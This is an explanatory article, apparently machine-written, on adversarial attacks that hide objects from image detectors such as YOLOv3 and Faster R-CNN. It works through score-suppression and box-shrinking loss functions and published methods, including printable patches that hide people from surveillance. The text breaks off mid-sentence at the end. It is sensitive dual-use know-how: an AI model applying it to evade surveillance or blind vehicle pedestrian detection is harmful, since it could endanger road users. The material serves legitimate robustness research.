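# Adversarial attacks on object detectors that suppress confidence scores and shrink predicted boxes

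## What a detector outputs and what the attack changes

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "person" or "car" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Vehicles use detectors to find traffic signs, surveillance systems use them to find intruders, and face-processing software first uses them to find the face. The later stages of these systems work only with the objects on the list. An adversarial attack on a detector is a deliberate change to the image, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the list wrong. One family of attacks removes objects from the list by pushing their confidence scores towards zero and shrinking their predicted boxes to almost nothing.

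### From the image to the final list

These attacks change numbers that a detector's user normally never sees. The easiest way to find them is to follow one image through a model. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) describes an old detector, but its outputs are easy to write down and several attack papers targeted it.

The first part of the model, the backbone, is a network of 53 convolutional layers. It turns the image into feature maps, which are grids of numbers in which each cell summarises one region of the picture. The second part, the head, turns the feature maps into scores and boxes. YOLOv3 does this at three resolutions, with grids of 13 by 13, 26 by 26 and 52 by 52 cells for an input of 416 by 416 pixels. Every cell predicts three boxes, which makes 10,647 candidate boxes in all (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019, *Daedalus*). The count is the same whatever the picture shows, so the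 detector returns an empty list for a photograph of a blank wall only because it discards every candidate.

On COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, each candidate consists of 85 numbers: four for the geometry of the box, one for objectness (the predicted probability that the box contains any object at all) and 80 class probabilities. The four geometric numbers are not yet coordinates. Each candidate starts from an anchor, a preset box shape of width p_w and height p_h, and the network predicts how to move and stretch it:

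b_x = σ(t_x) + c_x

b_y = σ(t_y) + c_y

b_w = p_w · exp(t_w)

b_h = p_h · exp(t_h)

Here t_x, t_y, t_w and t_h are the raw outputs of the network, and c_x and c_y give the position of the grid cell. The logistic function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, so the centre of the box stays inside its cell. The width and height use an exponential, which is always positive, so neither can be negative, and adding to t_w multiplies the width. Redmon and Farhadi's nine anchors range from 10 by 13 pixels to 373 by 326. For the anchor 116 pixels wide, t_w = 0 gives a box 116 pixels wide and t_w = −3 gives one about 6 pixels wide.

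During training, the objectness target is 1 for the anchor that overlaps a real object more than any other anchor does. Redmon and Farhadi wanted a box to be able to count as both "woman" and "person", so they predicted class probabilities with 80 independent yes-or-no classifiers instead of a softmax, which forces the probabilities to sum to one. An attack can therefore push all 80 probabilities towards zero together, whereas under a softmax one can fall only if another rises.

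Wang and colleagues write a candidate's confidence score as its objectness times its largest class probability. An objectness of 0.9 and a probability of 0.8 for "car" give a confidence of 0.72. An attacker can therefore drive the confidence to zero by driving either factor to zero.

Two filters then reduce the 10,647 candidates to a handful. The first discards every box whose confidence is below a detection threshold set by the operator (some implementations compare objectness alone with the threshold). The remaining boxes still include many near-copies, because neighbouring cells and anchors respond to the same object. The second filter, non-maximum suppression (NMS), removes these copies. It uses intersection over union (IoU) to measure how much two boxes overlap, dividing the area they share by the area they cover together. If two boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and one is 20 pixels to the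 right of the other, they share 8,000 square pixels and cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. If the distance is 50 pixels, the IoU is 0.33.

NMS treats each class separately:

1. Sort the boxes of the class by confidence.
2. Move the box with the highest confidence to the final list.
3. Delete every remaining box whose IoU with that box reaches a set limit.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no boxes remain.

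With a limit of 0.5, NMS keeps only one of the two boxes that are 20 pixels apart, but keeps both of the boxes that are 50 pixels apart. The rule is hard-coded, and Wang and colleagues point out that it is not differentiable. An attacker who wants to use gradients therefore usually computes the loss from the candidate boxes before NMS, and relies on the filters to turn changes in those boxes into changes in the final detections.

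### Detectors built differently

Faster R-CNN (Ren et al., 2015) works in two stages. First, a region proposal network scans the feature map and gives each anchor an objectness score and a corrected box. An image of 1000 by 600 pixels has roughly 20,000 anchors, and NMS with an IoU limit of 0.7 leaves about 2,000 proposals. In ordinary use, the 300 highest-scoring proposals go on to a second network, which assigns each a class and adjusts its box again. The detector can therefore miss an object at either stage, because its proposal ranks too low or the second network classifies the proposal as background.

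*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, which uses neither anchors nor NMS. DETR has a fixed set of 100 slots, or queries, each of which outputs one box and one set of class probabilities. Since most images contain far fewer than 100 objects, the classes include "no object". Training matches each real object with exactly one slot and pushes all the other slots towards "no object", so the model learns not to produce duplicates. Carion and colleagues found that applying NMS after the last layers slightly lowered accuracy because it deleted correct boxes. DETR has no separate objectness output and its class probabilities sum to one, so hiding an object means moving probability into the "no object" class.

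### How to tell that a detector has failed

The usual measure of a detector's accuracy is mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a real object meets a threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of returned boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. To compute average precision for one class, the evaluator ranks all boxes of that class by confidence, computes precision and recall at each point down the ranking, and averages the precision over a range of recall levels. The mean over all classes is the mAP. The score depends heavily on the IoU threshold. The largest version of YOLOv3 scored 57.9% at a threshold of 0.5, but 33.0% on COCO's stricter measure, which averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

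Ren and colleagues measured how much the scores and the box corrections of their proposal network each contribute to mAP, using a detector trained on other proposals. The detector reached 55.1% with the 100 best-scoring proposals, 44.6% with 100 picked at random, and 55.8% with 1,000 picked at random. The scores matter because they determine which proposals are kept, and they matter less when more are kept. Removing the box corrections, with 300 proposals, lowered mAP from 56.8% to 52.1%.

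mAP can miss attacks on confidence because, as Redmon and Farhadi complained, scores affect it only through their order within each class. If an attack halved every score, the mAP would stay the same, provided that the evaluator kept the low-scoring boxes. But a deployed detector with a threshold of 0.5 would report no objects, so it is worth reporting a second measure as well. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) add an attack success rate, which for hiding attacks is the share of objects detected in the clean image that no box covers in the altered one.

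### Gradient attacks in their simplest form

Training a detector and attacking it rest on the same calculation. In training, an engineer computes how a loss changes with the model's parameters and adjusts the parameters. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and computes how a loss changes with the pixels. The result, the gradient, gives for every colour value in the image the direction in which a small change would raise or lower the loss. Chow and colleagues write the basic attack as a loop, which in the most common case comes to this:

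x_new = Clip( x_old − α · sign(gradient of L at x_old) )

The attacker starts from the original image x, runs the detector, and computes the loss L and its gradient. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction for each pixel value, so every value moves up or down by the same small step α. The clip then keeps each value within the perturbation budget, the limit on how far the attack may alter the image. If the budget is 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a value that began at 120 has to stay between 112 and 128. The attacker repeats the loop tens or hundreds of times. Only the choice of L determines what kind of mistake the detector will make.

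One common budget limits how much each pixel can change (the L∞ norm). Others limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation (L2) or the number of pixels that change (L0). An adversarial patch, which an attacker can print and stick on an object, can change pixels by any amount, but only within a small area.

The loop needs the gradient, which can't be computed without the model's parameters. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard terms for what an attacker knows. A white-box attacker has complete knowledge of the victim model, including its parameters and gradients. A black-box attacker has none of this knowledge, and can only send images to the model and observe its outputs, or build the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the victim. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge.

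Black-box conditions may protect the defender much less in practice than they appear to. Wang and colleagues found that 1,561 of 1,696 object-detection projects on GitHub used one of seven models. Nearly all the code they examined could also load pretrained parameters. An attacker who prepares a perturbation on the popular public models therefore has a fair chance of having used the victim's model or one very close to it. The survey dates from 2019, however, and public repositories may not reflect what companies deploy.

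### Hiding, inventing and relabelling

Chow and colleagues distinguish three goals an attacker may have: hiding objects that are present, inventing objects that are not, and changing the labels while leaving the boxes in place. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) uses "hiding" and "appearing" for the first two, and *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception, uses "hiding" and "appearance". In Chow and colleagues' method, hiding and inventing objects differ only in the sign of the update step. Both use the objectness part of the detector's training loss, computed as if the image contained no objects. Steps that lower this loss remove the detections, and steps that raise it fill the output with false ones.

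Relabelling an object looks harder than hiding it. In *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), a study of cameras that watch for disguised uncrewed boats, a printable patch on the hull made a small YOLO detector miss the boat in 6 of 33 images and a large one in 8 of 35, when the attacker had full access to the models. Across 420 attempts at all levels of access, no patch turned a hostile label into a benign one. The image counts are small, but *Out-of-the-box* (2025), which compares black-box attacks that query the detector, shows the same pattern under one tight L2 budget. The attacks removed a prediction in 1.9% to 4.4% of cases and changed one in at most 0.6%. One would expect roughly this from the pipeline, because an attacker can hide an object just by pushing its scores below the threshold, but to relabel it must lower one class score, raise another and keep the detector from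 discarding the box.

### From wrong labels to a loss on scores and boxes

One of the earliest attacks on detectors, Dense Adversary Generation, targeted class labels. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*. They assigned a wrong label to each proposal from a Faster R-CNN by randomly permuting the classes. Their loss is the sum, over all proposals, of the score for the correct class minus the score for the wrong one. At each step they computed the gradient only for the proposals that the detector still classified correctly, and they stopped when none were left or after 150 steps.

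An altered image produces new proposals, which the detector might classify correctly, so Xie and colleagues attacked many more proposals at once. They raised the IoU limit of the NMS step inside the proposal network from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000. Almost any new proposal would then lie within a few pixels of one they had already attacked. On one of their models, mAP fell from 69.14% to 5.92%. When they randomly scrambled the same perturbation before adding it, mAP fell only to 68.68%, which shows that the damage came almost entirely from the pattern of the changes rather than their size.

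Dense Adversary Generation needs proposals to relabel, and Chow and colleagues note that it cannot directly attack single-stage detectors such as YOLOv3. It also uses only class scores, while later attacks use objectness, box geometry or both. Chow and colleagues' own hiding attack uses only objectness, so it works on both single-stage and proposal-based detectors. Robust Adversarial Perturbation, which they also describe, still targets the proposal network, but its loss has two parts: the logarithm of each proposal's objectness and the squared distance between its box and a set of large offsets. Lowering the first suppresses the proposal, and lowering the second pulls the box away from the object.

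Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Active Defense Persistence*, use a loss of the same general shape, in their case to stop face detectors from gathering photographs for deepfake training:

L_output = (1/N) · Σ ( s_i² + ‖b_i − b_target,i‖₁ )

The sum runs over N predicted boxes. For the i-th box, s_i is the confidence score, b_i holds the four predicted coordinates, and b_target,i holds the four coordinates of a target box of minimal size. The double bars denote the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the coordinates. The first term is the score term and the second is the box term. The attacker minimises L_output, which reaches zero only when every score is zero and every box coincides with its target.

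As a made-up example, suppose a face detector returns one box with confidence 0.9 and corners at (0.30, 0.20) and (0.60, 0.80), in fractions of the image size, and the target is the point at the centre of that box. The score term is 0.81. The coordinates differ from the target by 0.15, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.30, so the box term is 0.90 and the loss is 1.71. If the attack lowers the confidence to 0.1 and moves the corners to (0.43, 0.46) and (0.47, 0.54), the score term falls to 0.01, the box term to 0.12 and the loss to 0.13.

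L_output contains no correct labels, unlike the loss of Dense Adversary Generation, so the attacker does not have to know what is in the picture. The attacker needs only the detector's predictions, a target box for each prediction, and the gradient of L_output with respect to the pixels.

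## How the score term drives confidence to zero

The score term in Zheng and colleagues' loss is s², the square of a box's confidence. Other attacks minimise s itself, or −log(1 − s). All three losses are zero when s is zero and grow as s grows, so minimising any of them pushes s towards zero. They differ in how strongly they push at each level of confidence, and this affects which boxes an attack works on first.

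### The push on a single box

A detector computes a score in two steps. The network outputs a raw number z, the logit, which can take any value. The logistic function then turns it into a score between 0 and 1, s = σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a logit of 4.6 gives 0.99. An attacker who changes the pixels x moves the logit, and the chain rule splits the gradient into three factors:

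∂L/∂x = (dL/ds) · (ds/dz) · (∂z/∂x)

The last factor describes how the logit responds to each pixel. It depends on the network and the image but not on the choice of loss. The middle factor is s(1 − s) for the logistic function. The first two factors together give the push on the logit:

- L = s gives 1 · s(1 − s) = s(1 − s)
- L = s² gives 2s · s(1 − s) = 2s²(1 − s)
- L = −log(1 − s) gives [1/(1 − s)] · s(1 − s) = s

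The third loss is the binary cross-entropy with a target of 0. Detectors such as YOLOv3 already use it in training to lower the objectness of boxes that contain no object.

| Score s | Logit z | Push with L = s | Push with L = s² | Push with L = −log(1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.090 | 0.162 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 0.090 | 0.018 | 0.10 |

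A very confident box sits at the flat upper end of the logistic curve, where changing z hardly changes s, so the gradient almost disappears if the loss is s or s². The slope of −log(1 − s) with respect to s is 1/(1 − s), which grows as s approaches 1 and exactly cancels this flatness. If the attacker could lower z directly, at a speed equal to the size of the gradient, reducing s from 0.99 to 0.5 would take about 6 units of time with −log(1 − s), 58 with s² and 108 with s.

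All three losses weaken as s approaches 0, and s² weakens fastest. Lowering s further, from 0.5 to 0.1, would take 10 units with −log(1 − s), 13 with s and 36 with s².

These differences matter less for an attack that keeps only the sign of the gradient, like the basic loop described earlier. If the loss contains a single box, the push is one positive number that multiplies every pixel's gradient. This doesn't change the signs, so all three losses produce the same step unless the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

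The form of the score loss starts to matter when it covers several boxes. Suppose one box scores 0.99 and another 0.5, and increasing a pixel's value would lower the first box's logit and raise the second's by the same amount. With s², the uncertain box has about 13 times the weight of the confident one in the gradient, so the attack decreases the pixel's value to lower the uncertain box's score. With −log(1 − s), the confident box has about twice the weight, so the attack increases the pixel's value instead. The size of the gradient also matters when the attacker adds a second term, such as the box term, because a score term with a tiny gradient has little effect on the combined gradient.

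Robust Adversarial Perturbation, the attack on proposal networks, minimises log(s). Its push is 1 − s, which is 0.01 for a box with confidence 0.99 and 0.9 for a box with confidence 0.1. It would therefore push hardest on boxes that already have low confidence, but Chow and colleagues' formula for the attack includes only foreground proposals.

### Which boxes the loss should count

An attacker also has to decide which candidate boxes to include in the loss. The simplest choice is to average over all of them, but nearly all of YOLOv3's 10,647 boxes already have scores close to zero. If 20 candidates on a person score 0.9 and the other 10,627 score 0.001, the loss L = s gives those 20 boxes only 14% of the total gradient with respect to the logits. They receive 63% with −log(1 − s) and 99% with s², because squaring makes small scores negligible. The squared loss therefore puts little weight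 on the background, although its gradient is weak for very confident boxes.

The attack can fail even when the mean confidence score is low. If one box stays at 0.9 and all the others fall to zero, the mean is 0.00008, but the detector still reports an object.

Minimising only the largest score avoids this problem. If the largest score is below the detection threshold, every score is below it, and the detector reports no objects. But each step uses the gradient of only one box, although several boxes usually cover the same object.

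Suppose a detector with a confidence threshold of 0.5 has two candidate boxes for one pedestrian. Box A scores 0.92, box B scores 0.88, and their IoU is 0.67. In the clean image, NMS keeps A and deletes B as a duplicate. If an attack lowers A's score to 0.30 but leaves B's unchanged, the threshold removes A and NMS no longer deletes B. The detector still reports the pedestrian, and suppressing the only box in the original output has lowered the reported confidence by just 0.04.

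An attack on the largest score would switch to B as soon as A fell below 0.88. It might then have to alternate between the two, although the scores of neighbouring boxes often fall together because they depend on many of the same pixels. An attack that used only the boxes in the first output would miss B. Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, avoid this by running the detector again at every iteration. They change only pixels inside the current boxes, and stop when the detector returns no boxes or the image reaches a set level of distortion. Their method raises the detector's whole training loss instead of minimising a separate score term, but it also succeeds when confidence falls below the threshold.

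A compromise is to include several of the strongest boxes in the score term. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first selects the ten candidates with the highest product of objectness and "person" probability. The term can also include every box above the detection threshold. *BadDet+* (2026) uses a penalty of this kind in a backdoor attack, where the attacker interferes with training so that the model later overlooks objects that carry a certain mark. The penalty rises sharply for boxes that overlap a marked object and whose logit for that object's true class is above a set boundary.

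With a hard cut-off at the threshold, a box that drops just below it no longer contributes to the loss, and a later step aimed at another box can raise its score above the threshold again. The yes-or-no decision also has no useful gradient. *AdvSerial* (2026), which attacks roadside pedestrian detectors, replaces that decision with a smooth success score that approaches 1 when the raw objectness is below the threshold and 0 when the detection survives.

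The threshold also makes the attacker's task easier, because no score has to reach zero. At a threshold of 0.5, a box with a score of 0.92 disappears once its logit falls from 2.44 to below 0. Lowering the score to 0.01 would require a logit of −4.60, a drop nearly three times as large. The detector discards the box in both cases, so the weak gradients at scores near zero don't prevent the attack from hiding the object.

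### Objectness, class probability or their product

Against a detector like YOLOv3, the attacker can minimise objectness o, class probability p or their product, which the detector uses to filter boxes. If the attacker minimises the product, L = o · p, the lower of the two factors gets the larger gradient. The gradient is op(1 − o) for the objectness logit and op(1 − p) for the class logit. If objectness is 0.98 and the probability of "person" is 0.80, these come to 0.016 and 0.157, so the gradient on the class logit is ten times as large.

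Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) compared all three options in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*. They wanted a printed square, about 40 by 40 centimetres, that a person could hold in front of the body to escape a detector. Earlier physical attacks had targeted stop signs, which all look alike, and as far as Thys and colleagues knew, nobody had tried one on a class as varied as people. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) still cites their patch as the early physical work on hiding people.

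The victim was YOLOv2, an older relative of YOLOv3 that predicts five boxes per grid cell. Thys and colleagues first ran it on the INRIA dataset of pedestrian photographs and treated its own detections as the correct answers. They pasted the patch at a fixed position on every detected person, with random changes of scale, brightness and contrast, added noise, and rotations of up to 20 degrees. Then they ran the detector again and adjusted the patch to reduce this loss, while the detector's parameters stayed fixed:

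L = α · L_nps + β · L_tv + L_obj

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. L_nps measures how far the patch's colours are from printable colours, and L_tv is large when neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Thys and colleagues chose the weights α and β by experiment. The other two versions of their attack replace objectness with the probability of "person" or with the product of the two.

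They tested the patches at a threshold of 0.4 and measured recall, the share of people that the detector still found:

| Patch | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Minimises class probability | 77.58% |
| Minimises the product | 39.31% |
| Minimises objectness | 26.46% |

The 100% figure is true by construction, because the detector's own output served as the ground truth. The random patch is the fairer baseline, since any patch held in front of the body covers part of the person. Compared with the random patch, the class patch lowered recall by less than 10 percentage points, and the objectness patch lowered it by more than 60.

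Thys and colleagues observed that minimising the class score tended to make the detector label a person as some other class, which YOLOv2's softmax over classes encourages. One patch that minimised the product of objectness and class score came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. They expected such a patch to transfer poorly to models trained without images of teddy bears. A patch that minimises only objectness is not tied to a particular class. The product's uneven gradient may explain why minimising it worked less well than minimising objectness alone, but the experiment did not test this.

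The result is old and comes from one detector and one dataset, but it influenced later work. Cao and colleagues write that minimising the maximum objectness became widespread after it. Of the eight later patch attacks they list, three use objectness alone, two use the product of objectness and class score, and one uses only the class score. The other two also use IoU. Nguyen and colleagues note that when a model has no separate objectness output, hiding attacks lower the class confidence or raise the score for "background" instead.

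SSD, a one-stage detector that appears in many attack papers, uses a softmax that includes a class for empty boxes, as DETR does. The natural loss is −log(p_bg), where p_bg is the background probability. Minimizing it pushes each object class's logit down with a strength equal to that class's probability, and pushes the background logit up with a strength of 1 − p_bg. If "person" has a probability of 0.90 and background 0.05, the two pushes are 0.90 and 0.95. The gradient of cross-entropy therefore also remains strong against a confident detection under a softmax.

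### TOG: the detector's own training loss with no objects

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, derived a hiding attack with little extra work from the loss that trains the detector. For YOLOv3, that loss has four parts. The first raises objectness for boxes responsible for a real object, and the second lowers it for boxes responsible for none. The third and fourth correct location and class, but only for boxes responsible for an object.

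Their hiding attack, TOG-vanishing, treats the image as empty, as described earlier. No box is then responsible for anything, three of the four parts are zero, and what remains is

L = λ · Σ −log(1 − C_i)

where C_i is the objectness of candidate i, the sum runs over all candidates and λ is a constant from training. This is the cross-entropy loss from the table above, with its strong push on confident boxes. The attacker needs no labels and does not have to choose which boxes to count.

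Chow and colleagues allowed each colour value to change by 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 8 on the usual scale to 255. They took at most ten steps of 0.008, so a pixel could reach its limit in four. In their later comparison of attacks, Chow and colleagues report these values of mAP on the PASCAL VOC test images, a benchmark with 20 classes, and on COCO:

| Detector | Benchmark | Clean mAP | mAP after TOG-vanishing |
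|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet53 backbone | VOC | 83.43% | 0.32% |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet backbone | VOC | 71.84% | 0.36% |
| Faster R-CNN | VOC | 67.37% | 0.14% |
| SSD, 300-pixel input | VOC | 76.11% | 5.54% |
| SSD, 512-pixel input | VOC | 79.83% | 6.23% |
| YOLOv3, Darknet53 backbone | COCO | 54.16% | 0.41% |

The attack took less than a second per image on the YOLOv3 models and both versions of SSD, and 1.66 seconds on Faster R-CNN. SSD kept the most accuracy, but even it kept little. Chow and colleagues also counted the detected objects at different confidence thresholds. The attack greatly reduced the count at every threshold for YOLOv3, SSD and Faster R-CNN, so it had not merely moved the scores below a single threshold.

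The same objective also works with one fixed perturbation for all images. In the original study, Chow and colleagues built such a perturbation from 12,800 training images. This took eight hours for the MobileNet version of YOLOv3, and adding the perturbation to a new image then took about a thousandth of a second. The fixed perturbation was less effective than one made for each image. On VOC, it lowered the Darknet53 model's mAP from 83.43% to 14.16%, but the larger SSD's only from 79.83% to 46.17%.

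An independent test casts some doubt on the near-zero figures. Nguyen and colleagues reimplemented TOG-vanishing in another software framework and ran it on COCO with ten iterations and a slightly larger perturbation budget of 10/255. The mAP of YOLOv3 fell from 52.8% to 32.1%, and that of Faster R-CNN fell from 58.1% to 40.2%. The first iteration had already lowered them to 39.9% and 44.8%, so the other nine took off only another 7.8 and 4.6 points.

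Nguyen and colleagues warn that they followed the published description as closely as they could, but their version may not match the original. They also used different pretrained parameters. The handling of weak boxes may also explain the difference, because an evaluation that keeps many low-scoring boxes preserves more of the mAP after an attack on confidence. Neither set of numbers is a safe measure of the method's strength in general. The loss clearly removes a large part of a detector's accuracy in ten steps, but whether it removes nearly all of it seems to depend on implementation details.

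### RPAttack: squared scores and very few pixels

TOG makes a small change to almost every pixel. In *RPAttack*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to change as few pixels as possible while hiding every object from YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN at once. Their loss is the mean squared error between each returned box's confidence, s, and zero, which is the mean of s² over those boxes.

Most of the method is about choosing which pixels to change. Huang and colleagues first let the attack change any pixel inside the detected boxes until neither detector finds an object, and add up the gradients along the way. They divide each box into small cells and select the five with the largest total gradient. They keep only the pixels in these cells that lie on a grid of thin lines. Then they start again from the original image and change only those pixels. If any objects are still detected, the attack adds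 a new patch every 100 iterations where the current gradient is largest. Once the number of detected boxes stops falling, it removes pixels whose change is less than a third of the average. A final pass removes any other pixels that don't affect the result.

On the VOC 2007 test images, both detectors missed every object, and mAP fell from 81.7% to 0. The attack changed 0.45% of the pixels on average, or 0.32% after the final pass. On 1,000 COCO images, it hid 99.9% of objects from YOLOv4 and 99.6% from Faster R-CNN by changing 0.42% of the pixels.

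Huang and colleagues also switched off parts of the method in turn, using only the VOC images that contain sheep. The attack removed 94.3% of the boxes from YOLOv4 and 89.2% from Faster R-CNN when it chose pixels by gradient but did not refine them. With refinement, it removed all the boxes and changed far fewer pixels. Adding a weight to balance the two detectors' gradients improved the overall score only from 3.670 to 3.671 with refinement in place.

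Squared scores evidently worked on confident boxes in RPAttack, although they would be expected to work poorly there, judging from the table of gradients. This may be because RPAttack takes sign steps, which discard the size of the gradient, and computes the loss from returned boxes instead of thousands of background candidates. It may also have helped that RPAttack allows up to 2,000 iterations on VOC and 4,000 on COCO, whereas TOG used ten. The two results don't show which loss is better, because the budgets, numbers of steps and victim detectors all differ.

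### What a low score leaves undone

An attack that stops as soon as the list of detections is empty may leave many boxes with scores just below the threshold. If an operator uses a threshold of 0.5 and the attack leaves a pedestrian's score at 0.45, the detection reappears when the operator lowers the threshold to 0.4, the value Thys and colleagues used to test their patches. Default thresholds vary, and the Faster R-CNN that Chow and colleagues attacked uses 0.70.

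Small changes in the scene, like a lower threshold, can make a suppressed detection reappear. *AdvSerial* describes how a slight movement of cloth can make the confidence jump back up, so the person flickers in and out of the detector's output.

An attacker can keep lowering scores below the detection threshold to gain a margin, but the weak gradients near zero matter at this stage. At a score of 0.05, the gradient with respect to the logit is 0.05 for −log(1 − s) and only about 0.005 for s². The size of the margin can be read from the residual confidence, but not from a success rate at one threshold. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* lists residual confidence among the usual measures of how hard an attack was.

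The score term also does not include the four box coordinates, so any change in them is a side effect of the changes to the pixels. Cao and colleagues point out that an attack on scores can suppress the boxes that fit a pedestrian well but leave a poorly fitting box with moderate confidence, which then becomes the final output. Such a box may count as a miss under the usual IoU requirement of 0.5, but a car would still brake for it.

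They therefore count a person as hidden only if no returned box overlaps the person at all, and an image as a success if at least one person in it is hidden. They applied this test to T-SEA, a patch attack that minimises objectness. A T-SEA patch made on YOLOv2 had a success rate of 52.28% against YOLOv3 by the usual measure, which counts each person separately, but succeeded in only 36.16% of images by the stricter test.

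Cao and colleagues also tried a loss that contained only the IoU between the predicted box and the person. It lowered the IoU to about 0.6, but the confidence stayed high enough for the detector to report the person, and the attack failed even on a single image.

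## How the box term shrinks predicted boxes

The box term grows with the size of the predicted box, so an attacker shrinks the box by minimising the term. Published attacks measure size in different ways, and the measure affects which boxes shrink and by how much.

### Formulas for the size of a box

Let a predicted box have width w, height h and confidence s, in an image of width W and height H.

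Zheng and colleagues use the L1 distance between the box and a minimal target box. Suppose the target is a single point (u, v) somewhere inside the box, and the corners of the box are (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂). The distance is then

(u − x₁) + (x₂ − u) + (v − y₁) + (y₂ − v) = w + h

The position of the point cancels out, so this box term is the width plus the height. For the earlier face box, 0.30 wide and 0.60 high, it was 0.90. If the box moves off the point, the loss also pulls it back.

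Another option is the square of the fraction of the image that the box covers, (wh/WH)². *Daedalus*, Wang and colleagues' attack on NMS, divides box dimensions by the image size in this way so that the term does not depend on the input resolution.

Lian, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Attack Anything*, multiply the width plus height by the confidence. They try to hide objects by changing only the background around them, and their box loss is

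L_box = average of s · ( |x₂ − x₁| + |y₂ − y₁| )

The box term averages over the detections in each class and then over the classes. In a photograph of 20 people and one dog, the dog's box therefore counts as much as all the people's boxes combined.

An attacker can also target the raw outputs from which the detector computes the box's size, such as t_w in YOLOv3's formula w = p_w · exp(t_w). A regression-offset loss such as (t_w − τ)² pulls t_w towards a chosen value τ.

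Raising the detector's own localisation loss is a less specific way to shrink boxes. Nguyen and colleagues give the standard form of this loss as the sum of squared errors in a box's position, width and height. An attack that increases this sum makes the predicted box less accurate, but the box may grow or move instead of shrinking.

### The pull on the width

The exponential has a simple derivative: ∂w/∂t_w = w. The chain rule then gives the pull of each loss on t_w:

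| Box term | Formula | Pull on t_w |
|---|---|---|
| Width plus height | w + h | w |
| Squared share of the image | (wh/WH)² | 2(wh/WH)² |
| Width plus height, weighted by confidence | s(w + h) | s · w |
| Squared distance to a target offset | (t_w − τ)² | 2(t_w − τ) |

When the loss is width plus height, its gradient with respect to t_w is proportional to the width, so it is ten times smaller for a box 10 pixels wide than for one 100 pixels wide. When the loss is the squared area, the gradient is 10,000 times smaller once both sides have shrunk to a tenth of their original length. The offset loss does not have this problem, because its gradient depends only on how far t_w is from its target.

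To shrink a box from 100 pixels to 10, an attack has to lower t_w by ln 10, or about 2.3. Shrinking it to 1 pixel requires lowering t_w by another 2.3, but the gradient of the first loss is much smaller by then. Suppose the attacker could lower t_w directly, at a speed equal to the gradient, with widths measured as fractions of the starting width. Shrinking the box to a tenth of its starting width would take 9 units of time, and shrinking it to a hundredth would take 99 in total.

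Lian and colleagues attack YOLOv5, which replaces the exponential with a squared logistic function. For small boxes, the gradient of the box term is still roughly proportional to the box's width.

The same formula gives large boxes more weight than small ones. If one car is 200 pixels wide and another is 20, the gradient of the loss w + h with respect to t_w is ten times as large for the wider box, even though both boxes need the same decrease in t_w to lose the same share of their width. An attacker who wants to shrink the boxes of distant objects as well as near ones can minimise the logarithm of the width instead, which makes this gradient 1 for every box.

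### Why a smaller box counts as a miss

Because benchmarks use IoU, what matters to them is the relative change in size. Suppose the clean prediction fits the object exactly and an attack multiplies both sides by a factor k below 1 without moving the centre. The new box lies entirely inside the old one. They share an area of k² · wh and together cover an area of wh, so

IoU = k² · wh / wh = k²

| Sides reduced to | IoU with the original box | Required fall in t_w and t_h |
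|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 2.30 |

A box shrunk to 70% of its original width and height just fails the usual IoU requirement of 0.5. Shrinking it this far takes less than a sixth of the fall in t_w needed to reach 10%, and it happens while the box term's shrinking effect is still strong. Under COCO's stricter measure, a box shrunk to 90% of its original width and height already fails three of the ten IoU thresholds.

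Predicted boxes rarely fit the object perfectly, so the attacker doesn't need to shrink them as much. If the clean box lies inside the object's true box and has an IoU of 0.8 with it, shrinking its sides to 79% of their length is enough to bring the IoU below 0.5.

Moving a YOLOv3 box achieves less than shrinking it, because the box's centre has to stay inside its grid cell. The cells of the coarsest grid are 32 pixels wide for a 416-pixel input. Even if an attack moved a 200 by 200 pixel box the full 32 pixels both sideways and downwards, the IoU with its old position would be 0.55. If the box fitted the object exactly before the attack, it would still count as correct.

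When a predicted box fails the IoU requirement, the evaluator counts both a missed object and a false detection, even if the confidence is still high. A high confidence makes the damage to mAP worse. Suppose an image contains two cars and the detector finds both, with confidences of 0.95 and 0.80. If an attack deletes the first box, average precision is 0.5, because the detector finds half the cars at a precision of 1. If the attack instead shrinks the first box enough to fail the IoU requirement, without changing its confidence, the false detection ranks first. Precision is then only 0.5 when the evaluator reaches the correct box, and average precision falls to 0.25.

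Shrinking a box lowers mAP more than removing it does, even though the shrunken box still marks a car in roughly the right place. A low mAP after an attack on boxes is therefore weak evidence that the attack hides objects from the detector.

Some attacks put IoU itself into the loss. *RAUCA* (2024), a method for designing camouflage textures for vehicles, computes for each box

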